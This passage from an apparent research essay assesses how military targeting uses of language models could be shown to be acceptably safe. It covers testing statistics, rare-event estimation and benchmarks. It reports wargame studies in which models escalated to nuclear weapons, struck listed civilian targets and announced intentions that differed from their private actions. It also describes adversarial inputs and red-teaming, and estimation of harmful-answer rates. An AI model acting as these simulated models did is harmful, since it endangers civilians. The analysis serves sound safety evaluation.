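Khlaaf and Myers West reject the idea that a military could avoid the problem by requiring only that the model do better than people. One reason is that machines fail in unfamiliar ways. Another is that Starr's tradition never used human error as the standard, since no human staff could take the place of a reactor. A safety threshold limits the harm a system does while serving its purpose, and they think that limit should be the same whether or not people used to do the job. They also cite research on self-driving cars, where misleading comparisons with human drivers have served to excuse unreliable software.

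The best reply is that tired analysts make mistakes too. Nobody can replace a targeting cell with a system that meets SIL 3, so a commander who rejects the model is left with the existing staff. Suppose the public threshold is one wrongful strike in 1,000, the staff manage one in 20, and the model would help them reach one in 50. Rejecting the model because it misses the threshold would keep the rate at one in 20, and people would die as a result. The rule on feasible precautions also supports this reply, because it compares what the attacker did with what the attacker could have done.

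This reply is strong, but it assumes that the number of strikes stays the same, and militaries buy these tools largely for speed. If a staff carries out 100 strikes a month and 10 percent are wrongful, that is 10 wrongful strikes. If using the model halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes, there are 15. A comparison with human performance therefore has to cover total harm over a period as well as the rate per strike, and it needs an accurate error rate for human staff doing the same work with the same information.

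Even a fair comparison cannot replace a threshold. If one strike in five was wrongful before the military adopted the model and one in ten is wrongful afterwards, the model is an improvement, but the military still has no case that its strikes are acceptably safe.

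## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Suppose someone with the authority to set a threshold requires fewer than one material error in 100 target assessments. Whoever writes the assurance case must then show that the model meets it. The obvious method is to test the model on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. A short calculation gives the number of cases needed, which is a few hundred at most for the two lowest safety integrity levels. Most of the difficulty is in the assumptions behind the calculation.

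### Counting failure-free trials

Let p be the chance that the model fails on a randomly chosen case. If the cases are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a run of successes so long that a model no better than the threshold would manage it at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

When p is small, this is roughly 3 ÷ p. For a threshold of one in 100, the exact formula gives 298.07, so the team needs 299 trials without a failure. The table applies the same formula to the upper limit of each level.

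| Level | Failure rate to rule out, per demand | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails | Failure-free hours needed on the hourly scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

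A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 ÷ p trials, because the team must add the chance of exactly one failure, n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none. The team must also decide in advance how many failures it will allow. If it plans for 299 trials, sees a failure and only then extends the test to 473, a model that fails once in 100 trials gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

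The 95 percent usually means that software worse than the threshold has at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that software which passed is good enough. If a vendor tests 100 models that each have a failure rate of exactly 1 percent, about five will pass 299 trials without a failure, and the vendor can offer those five for sale.

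Still, the number of trials does not rule out testing for the lower levels. A language model can produce 2,995 assessments in an afternoon. If an analyst needs half an hour to check each one, SIL 2 takes about 150 hours of checking, SIL 3 takes 1,500 (most of a working year) and SIL 4 takes 15,000. The number of trials is a bigger obstacle for stricter figures. Craig Martell's "five nines" would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. The two figures derived earlier from MIL-STD-882E, one in 60 million and one in 60 billion, would need 180 million and 180 billion.

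Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that testing can go faster for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly on a test bench. This exception fits targeting better than flight control. At a tenth of a second per test, the same target would take 1.3 years for a system that gets one input a day, and 16 days for one that gets an input a month. But they added that someone must still decide whether each answer is correct, and that this often takes longer than producing it. Checking a language model's answer nearly always takes longer than generating it.

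IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard recommends it most strongly at SIL 4, while another acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### What the count takes for granted

The formula assumes that every trial is a fresh, independent draw. A team short of real material may instead write ten wordings of each scenario, so that 300 prompts contain only 30 scenarios. Survey statisticians have a correction for clusters like these:

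effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per scenario, and ρ measures how strongly results within a scenario agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always the same). The formula was designed for averages and is only a rough guide for test runs with no failures, but it shows how much evidence can be lost when results within a scenario agree.

| ρ | Effective trials out of 300 | Failure rate that a clean run rules out |
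|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1 percent |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8 percent |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3 percent |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5 percent |

In the last row, a run that looked like evidence for SIL 2 barely supports SIL 1. Real models are probably somewhere in the middle. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. They found that the chance of a harmful answer could change by several orders of magnitude between wordings with the same meaning. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the chance ranged from about one in a million to 19 percent. Testing rewordings therefore adds information, but testing a scenario in one wording gives only weak evidence about the same scenario in another.

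Salako and Zhao examined how slight doubt about the independence of test results affects an assessor's confidence. In their example, the assessor gives a 5 percent chance that successes and failures come in clusters. As clean results accumulate, the lowest confidence in the failure-rate claim consistent with that belief rises, peaks, and then falls towards zero. A very long clean run may mean that the cases were too easy or that the checkers were missing failures.

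The test cases must also match the operational profile. Suppose a translation model makes a material error in 0.1 percent of clear recordings and 5 percent of noisy ones. If 5 percent of the test recordings are noisy, the measured rate is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0035.

If 40 percent of the calls at the front are noisy, the real rate is about 0.021, six times higher, though the model has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, saw no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment is. Here a team could at least re-weight its results for the things it knows make a recording hard, but not for difficulties it has never encountered. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI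 into Weapons*, argues from the experience of driverless cars that only real-world testing uncovers such latent failures, and that relying on simulation alone could be catastrophic for weapons.

In war, the enemy tries to change the inputs a model receives. If a model errs once in a million messages because it mishandles one rare phrase, an enemy who discovers the phrase can put it in every message. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare failures partly because inputs that almost never appear in training can become common once an adversary chooses them. Random trials, however many, support a failure-rate claim only for an enemy who has not yet adapted. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail, can find the phrase, but it gives no failure rate because the testers' inputs are not a random sample.

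Then there is the answer key. If 1 percent of its labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 30 times in 2,995 trials. A model that really fails once in 1,000 will make about three true errors, which are lost among the 30 false ones, so this key cannot verify a 0.1 percent claim. Reviewers can re-examine every disagreement between the model and the key, and that will remove most of the false alarms. It won't reveal the cases in which the model and the key make the same mistake. If checkers overlook a share m of the model's errors, then a clean run of n trials supports only

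p < 3 ÷ (n × (1 − m)).

If checkers miss half of the errors, 2,995 clean trials support a claim of at most one failure in 500, instead of one in 1,000. If they miss nine in ten, the trials support only one in 100. The share of errors missed is presumably highest for omissions, and it also depends on where the answer key comes from. An earlier model's summaries take little work to use as a key, but they may share the new model's blind spots. For many nominations no file contains the truth, because whether a man was a fighter may remain in dispute long after the strike.

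All of this evidence applies to one version of the system, meaning one combination of model weights, prompt, searchable documents and sampling settings. Littlewood and Strigini argued that fixing a fault in a program may introduce a new one, with no upper limit on how bad it might be, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time. Retraining a language model changes far more than a typical repair does. If a vendor replaced its model every three months, a working year's worth of checking would become obsolete four times a year. The team could argue that the new version is similar enough for some of the evidence to carry over, but it would need evidence for that too.

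### What earlier evidence can add

So far the team has acted as if it knew nothing about the failure rate before the first trial. Bayesian methods let an assessor start with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is, and update it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that when the prior contains almost no information, a system that has run for some period without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for the same period again before it first fails. Showing a median of a billion hours before the first failure would therefore take a billion hours of testing without a failure. Applied to cases instead of hours, the result means that after 299 assessments without a material error, there are even odds of one within the next 300. A tool that writes 1,000 assessments a month would produce those 300 in about nine days.

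An assessor can justify a failure-rate claim with less testing by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable, but the claim then rests mostly on that belief. In one example, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but is prepared to test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

An assessor might base such a belief on the developer's record. If a method has produced n good systems in n attempts, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next system is also good is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For a company whose last five models all met the threshold, that chance is 6/7, or 86 percent. Even that figure holds only if somebody verified all five and the sixth is the same sort of product.

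Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to commit only to statements backed by evidence, such as "I am 90 percent sure that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands". The calculation then finds the worst conclusion compatible with those statements. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares this method with an ordinary prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In both columns below, the goal is to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 demands all succeed. The cautious assessor accepts only two statements from the ordinary prior, a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate is below one in a million and a one-in-10,000 chance that it is below one in 10,000.

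| Failures seen so far | Total demands needed, ordinary prior | Total demands needed, cautious assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

Assuming only what the evidence supports requires about ten times as many trials when nothing fails, and about five times as many after several failures. With some sets of beliefs, no run of successes after a single failure will ever be long enough to support the claim.

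Salako and Muhammad list evidence that can justify a stronger prior: long successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process and the people involved. This evidence can be strong for a nuclear protection system, but all of it is weak for a language model. Chatbots have answered billions of questions, but few of those resembled a noisy intercept in a local dialect. Code analysis and process evidence face the obstacles already described for IEC 61508. An assessor of conventional software may also assign some probability to its having no faults, which allows confidence to approach certainty after enough failure-free trials. An assessor can't do this for current language models, because users have already found mistakes in all of them.

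Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that testing alone is insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks. In their view, critical systems also require a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible at present for machine learning. They agree that much recent work has made AI more reliable, but say it does not amount to assurance, which requires a justified limit on how often the system fails. Their conclusion about testing is convincing for failure rates like one in a billion, but a claim of one in 100 is modest enough to test directly, provided that the team can defend the profile and the answer key.

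### Estimating rare errors without waiting for them

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make errors more common on purpose and then correct the estimate. Suppose a model gives a certain bad output once in 10,000 runs, and researchers build an altered version that gives it once in ten. Each bad output from the altered version counts as a thousandth of a failure, because the alteration made it a thousand times more likely. In 500 runs they see about 50 bad outputs, and 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 gives the original rate of one in 10,000. In practice, each output needs its own weight, because the alteration doesn't change every output's probability by the same factor. The estimate also goes wrong if the altered version rarely produces some kind of failure that the original produces.

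Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on very small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true values with about four billion random inputs and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best. A second approach, which fits a curve to the model's internal activity and extrapolates, did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. It treats parts of that activity as independent, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this mainly causes overestimates, which are safer than underestimates.

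Later work has tested larger models and whole answers. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition would, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also showed that running each question only once is misleading. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked once at its most predictable setting. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Their method requires another language model to judge the answers and access to the tested model's weights, which a military customer of a closed model may not have.

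In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion on two small models. Plain sampling would take about 100 billion runs to measure such a probability to within 10 percent. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95 percent of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, a margin wider than a SIL band. They also warn that the method can miss an entire type of failure even when its internal checks show no problem. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one, and devote more of the sampling budget to partial outputs that seem likely to lead to the event.

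Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across questions instead. They measure how likely each test question is to draw out a bad answer, then use the ten worst to project how likely the worst question in a much larger set is to do so. When they went from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their tests of the worst question, 34 percent of forecasts were too low. The method assumes that the test questions and the later ones come from the same source, so the problem of the operational profile remains.

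Researchers can do some of this testing from outside a closed model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts are artificial strings generated from another model's vocabulary, and the paper describes its results as reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

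All these methods need a quick way to recognise bad outputs, because they may have to inspect thousands. That is easy for a forbidden word or an overlong answer. A program could also detect a grid reference that appears in a summary but not in its source, so a team could probably estimate the rate of that particular fabrication quite well. No program can reliably detect that a summary left out the family who moved back in. The methods that hold the prompt fixed are further limited because they measure only the randomness in the model's sampling. If a model mistranslates one dialect word every time, they will miss the error if the team never tries an input containing that word.

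### Guarantees and impossibility proofs

Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee without any theory of how the model works. It returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose a team has 999 intercepts with verified meeting places, and a model that scores candidate places, with lower scores for better fits. The team sorts the scores of the 999 true places from lowest to highest and, for 99 percent coverage, takes the 990th as the cut-off. For a new intercept, the system returns every place that scores at or below the cut-off, perhaps "bridge" and "market". This set will contain the true place at least 99 percent of the time.

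The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new intercept could have appeared anywhere among the old ones without changing the probabilities. This assumption fails if the enemy adopts new code words or operations move to another front. The 99 percent is also an average, so coverage could be 99.9 percent for one dialect and 80 percent for another. The sets may also be too large to be useful. A list of 40 streets counts as correct if it includes the right one, but it helps a planner very little. The method doesn't save many labels either. Guaranteeing 99.9 percent coverage requires at least 999 verified cases, because with fewer, the only set that meets the guarantee is one containing every possible answer.

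Formal verification goes further than testing by proving that a network's output has some property for every input in a defined region. For example, it can prove that an image classifier keeps the same label no matter how each pixel changes within a small limit. Engineers have verified properties of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 300 artificial neurons each. For common types of network, the time a proof takes can grow exponentially with size, and large language models have billions of parameters. Faster provers would help with that, but engineers would still need a formula for "this summary leaves out nothing that matters" before they could prove it. Littlewood and Strigini similarly noted that a proof about conventional software applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Bloomfield and Rushby call current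 proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

Some theorems often quoted as proof that no language model can be safe do not rule out low failure rates. *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that for any computable model there is a computable set of correct answers from which the model departs infinitely often, and the paper counts every departure as a hallucination. The theorem sets no minimum on how often the inputs that cause errors occur, so it is compatible with one error in a trillion uses. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) does give a rate. If a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, it must invent answers about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at a rate roughly equal to the fraction of such facts that appeared only once in training. A model that has learned to decline to answer can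 avoid this, and the result does not apply to summarising a supplied document, which does not involve recalling isolated facts.

Both theorems rule out the claim that a model will never fabricate anything, but neither rules out the claim that it makes a material error in fewer than one assessment in 100.

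## What tests of language models have measured

An assurance case for targeting needs the rate of material errors per translation, nomination or engagement, measured on inputs like those of the war in question. Researchers have tested language models on factual quizzes, long documents, simulated wars and air-planning exercises, but most of the percentages they have published measure something else, and some don't measure errors at all.

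### Cummings's argument for a ban

Cummings argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* that governments should keep generative AI out of weapon control until researchers can model and predict hallucinations (answers that a model makes up in whole or in part). The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, rests on the claims that generative AI reasons poorly and that nobody can tell when it will hallucinate.

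Most of the evidence about poor reasoning comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Without substantial human help, GPT-4 produced a successful plan in about 12 percent of attempts. In a route-planning test it succeeded 10.3 percent of the time, or 14.7 percent when researchers tried to help it visualise a grid. On complex eye diagnoses its average accuracy was between 43.1 and 67.6 percent, and trainee doctors did far better. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on a trial benchmark of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That benchmark differs from the GPT-4 tests, so the scores can't be compared directly, but GPT-4's failures no longer show what generative AI is unable to do.

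The claim about prediction has held up better. Cummings compares language models with driverless cars, which sometimes brake for objects that aren't there. Such braking has caused about twice as many crashes as failing to detect real objects. If engineers knew that shadows in tunnels made it more likely, they could fit brighter headlights. Cummings argues that we don't have comparable knowledge of when a language model will hallucinate, and calls for a national research programme to acquire it and for physical test ranges.

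An assurance case needs an error rate that stays stable, or changes in ways engineers can forecast, when conditions change. It doesn't need to predict each error, just as a case for relays doesn't need to predict which relay will stick. The hallucination rates that Cummings collects suggest how much a model's error rate can change. In one study, a model that could look up documents still hallucinated in 27.6 percent of news summaries, and in 68.6 percent of cases when it had to turn data into text.

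A military could test the claim about prediction directly. Before using a translation model on a new front, it would write down the error rate it expects there, then have linguists measure the real one. After 20 forecasts, it would know whether they are usually wrong by a factor of two or a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts of harmful answers in roughly this way, but their later questions came from the same source as the earlier ones, while material from a new front would come from a different source.

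Cummings would ban generative AI from both control and targeting, and considers it unready for weapons even as an assistive tool, so the ban covers functions (b) and (c). It is less clear whether the ban covers function (a), because the paper lists language translation among the benign uses but also defines a safety-critical system as one that can directly or indirectly injure or kill. A system that translates a phone call meets that definition once a planner takes an address from the translation.

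### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a quiz on business, health, law, science, software and the humanities, in which a model can answer or decline. The rate is

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The formula for the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so the rate is not a probability of failure on demand. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the last has a hallucination rate of 100 percent. Another model that gets ten right, declines 81 and guesses wrongly on nine has a rate of 10 percent, although it makes nine times as many mistakes.

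In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11 percent. In November Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a separate measure, the share of questions answered correctly. The share of all questions answered wrongly is closer to what an assessor wants, and for some models it can be calculated from the published scores.

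| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of any model on the October list, but it seldom declined to answer, so its wrong-answer rate was 22 percent, compared with 5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. SIL 1 allows a failure rate of up to 10 percent. Taken at face value, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate would be within that limit and Claude Fable 5.1's would be about twice the limit.

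Both numbers depend on how hard the quiz is. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. The quiz also tests memory, whereas an analyst normally gives the model a document to work from. The quiz most resembles targeting work when a planner asks a chatbot what a building is used for and the model answers from what it learned in training.

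The quiz provides some evidence against Cummings on prediction. Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered 89 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, which suggests some models can detect many of the gaps in their factual knowledge. Declining does little harm in a planned strike, since an analyst can look the answer up. But a model may confuse two streets with similar names even when it has no gap in its knowledge to detect.

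These figures also go out of date quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks later, the test questions had changed too, so an assessor could not apply the September figure to the new model.

### Summaries and translations

Tests that supply the document are a better guide to function (a). GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the data company Surge AI, tests models on questions about 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. Experts specified in advance, in 1,275 criteria, what the answers must contain. In September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2 percent of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

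A failure rate of 67 percent is nearly seven times the SIL 1 limit, but a task counts as failed if the model misses a single criterion. There are about 13 criteria per document. If each document is one task and the model meets each criterion independently with probability c, then

c¹³ ≈ 0.332, so c ≈ 0.92.

On that rough assumption, the model misses about 8 percent of individual criteria, which would fall within SIL 1. The assessor has to decide whether one demand is a whole report or one fact in it, and whether a missed criterion is a material error. Many misses presumably are not material. Criteria written in advance do catch omissions, but an expert has to read every document first.

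Artificial Analysis runs a legal-work benchmark with the software company Harvey. It has 120 private tasks, and three judges grade each piece of work. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, judged against the source documents. A military could use the same rule in a targeting benchmark, giving no credit to work that contains an error that could change a strike.

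The European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45 percent of cases, according to Voronoi, a website that publishes charts. This figure is less useful because the assistants were answering questions about current events, and some of the problems came from finding or citing the wrong source. An intelligence summary starts from a known recording, so it avoids that kind of error, but it can still contain omissions and misattributions.

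The usual translation scores measure average quality, which can hide the errors that matter. Many automatic methods compare the model's words with a reference translation by a person. If the reference is "The family has not left the house" and the model writes "The family has left the house", every word the model wrote is in the reference, so the score will be high, but a planner may conclude that the house is empty.

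Persian uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator has to infer which is meant. A model that guesses "he" may turn a remark about somebody's sister into one about the man under surveillance. Spoken Arabic varies widely between regions and differs from the written standard. A high score on written news in either language is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would translate a phone call on a bad line.

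Cross-lingual tests don't necessarily measure translation. In one part of *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025), researchers gave models English reports about human rights defenders, with instructions in seven languages, including Arabic. This shows whether the language of the instructions changes the result, but not whether the model would have understood the same report in Arabic.

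A test that could support a claim about function (a) would use recordings from the actual theatre and count each call as one demand. Linguists would mark only material errors. If they found none in 299 calls, that would rule out a material error rate of 1 percent, and an army that already employs linguists could check that many calls.

### Simulated nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran wargames in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

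On each turn, each side assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of them without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

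| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so 7 percent is a single case. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the program changed its choice to a more escalatory one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

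Marcus (2026), in *Code Red for Humanity?*, repeated a press report that the models "went for the nuclear option" in 95 percent of cases. In Payne's paper, 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations. Payne distinguishes this from using a nuclear weapon.

Even the correct figures are not error rates. Someone can check an address or a man's identity against the truth, but there is no known correct answer to whether the leader of an invented country should have escalated on turn 12. The models were also playing to win under rules that rewarded territory, and in some games a deadline made defeat final. Escalation won several of those games. Comparing 86 percent of games with SIL 1's limit of failure on 10 percent of demands would therefore be meaningless, however appalling the choices may be. The models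 played heads of state, so the experiment does not bear directly on any of the three functions. The closest real use would be a tool that recommends courses of action to a commander.

One part of the experiment could be checked for accuracy, because the models forecast the opponent's next action and the game recorded what the opponent then did. Payne scored the actions on a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out war. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponent's aggression. Intelligence analysts also misjudge adversaries, and a military could measure this kind of error in exercises.

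The effect of deadlines matters more for an assurance case. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games, or one in six, and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause. Even so, a team that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it behaved under a deadline. This weakens the case for using calm tests to predict behavior in a crisis, and it supports Cummings's view that such systems are hard to predict.

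The models' written reasons give little protection to an officer who relies on them. When GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the final turn of one game, it described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". In other games, Gemini correctly warned that its opponent's record of bluffing might hide a real attack, but then wrongly forecast restraint.

Earlier wargames had similar results. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Changes in how the scenario was framed also strongly affected the models' behavior. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

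### Strikes on civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) comes closer to targeting. Drinkall, at the Oxford Internet Institute, simulated an air conflict between six invented nations, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, each nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of these actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

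GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each went through 30 simulations. Drinkall reports that the models violated the rule of distinction in 16.7 to 66.7 percent of simulations, depending on the model. A simulation counted as a violation if it included at least one civilian strike. Each simulation contains 84 national turns (6 × 14), so the violation rate per turn is much lower.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Civilian strikes per 100 national turns |
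|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 1.1 |

All three models exceed the SIL 1 limit when the rate is calculated per simulation, Llama 3.1 by a factor of nearly seven, but all are within it when the rate is calculated per turn. Critics will probably quote the per-simulation rates and vendors the per-turn rates. Neither is a rate per demand for a real tool, because most turns did not call for a strike and nobody asked the models to assess a particular target.

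The legal violation is clearer here than in Payne's games, because striking a refugee camp is unlawful in any scenario, barring unusual facts that the simulation left out. But the models chose a target that was listed as a "refugee camp", so they did not misidentify it. In function (b), a person would see that label on the nomination and could reject it at once. The more dangerous error for a reviewed system is labelling a refugee camp as a barracks, and this experiment could not produce that error. The experiment is more relevant to function (c), where nobody reads the label before the weapon strikes.

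Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged the models to use them, and that there was no comparison with human players. The sample is also small, so a result of five simulations out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 35 percent. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and military versions may behave differently.

The experiment also measures how consistent a model is when someone repeats the same test. GPT-4o ordered a civilian strike in about a third of its simulations and in the rest it did not. The chance that two of its simulations disagree is therefore

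2 × ⅓ × ⅔ ≈ 44 percent.

Drinkall set the conflict in three regions and found that region had no significant effect on civilian strikes. Most of the variation therefore probably came from chance in the models' sampling and from how each game then developed. If a general had watched a single run with no civilian strikes, it would have shown very little about what the model would do in other runs.

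Results got worse as sessions went on. Drinkall gave every civilian or dual-use strike a casualty value based on three historical attacks of that kind, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The values are crude, but the average rose for all three models. An evaluator who asks one question at a time would miss this increase, which might appear in a planning tool that keeps a whole night's exchanges in memory.

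Other researchers have tested legal behaviour by giving models unlawful orders and counting refusals. Drinkall names Mavi and colleagues (2025) as one of the few examples. The resulting refusal rate is at least a rate per demand, but it covers only openly illegal orders, and most wrongful strikes start from an order that looks lawful.

Drinkall's results can still serve as a defeater in an assurance case. If a vendor claims that its model will never propose a strike on a protected site, a single simulated proposal by that version refutes the claim, though it doesn't establish how often the model would propose such strikes in actual use.

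### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI tools on work its officers do, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams spend about two weeks building planning tools, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of human crews. The published accounts don't identify the companies or which tools used language models.

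In the summer of 2025, DASH 2 tested AI tools for choosing a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Henley reports in an official Air Force story, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent.

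That last detail shows that developers can sometimes fix a large share of errors quickly, but it also means that a single systematic failure spoiled at least a fifth of the recommendations.

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, described the errors as subtle in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, an error that a reader would miss without checking the forecast.

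DASH 3, in September 2025, gave the human crews and the tools harder problems, such as protecting a drifting warship or planning an attack with support from cyber and space units. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". Human crews took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans passed. The organisers saw no hallucinations.

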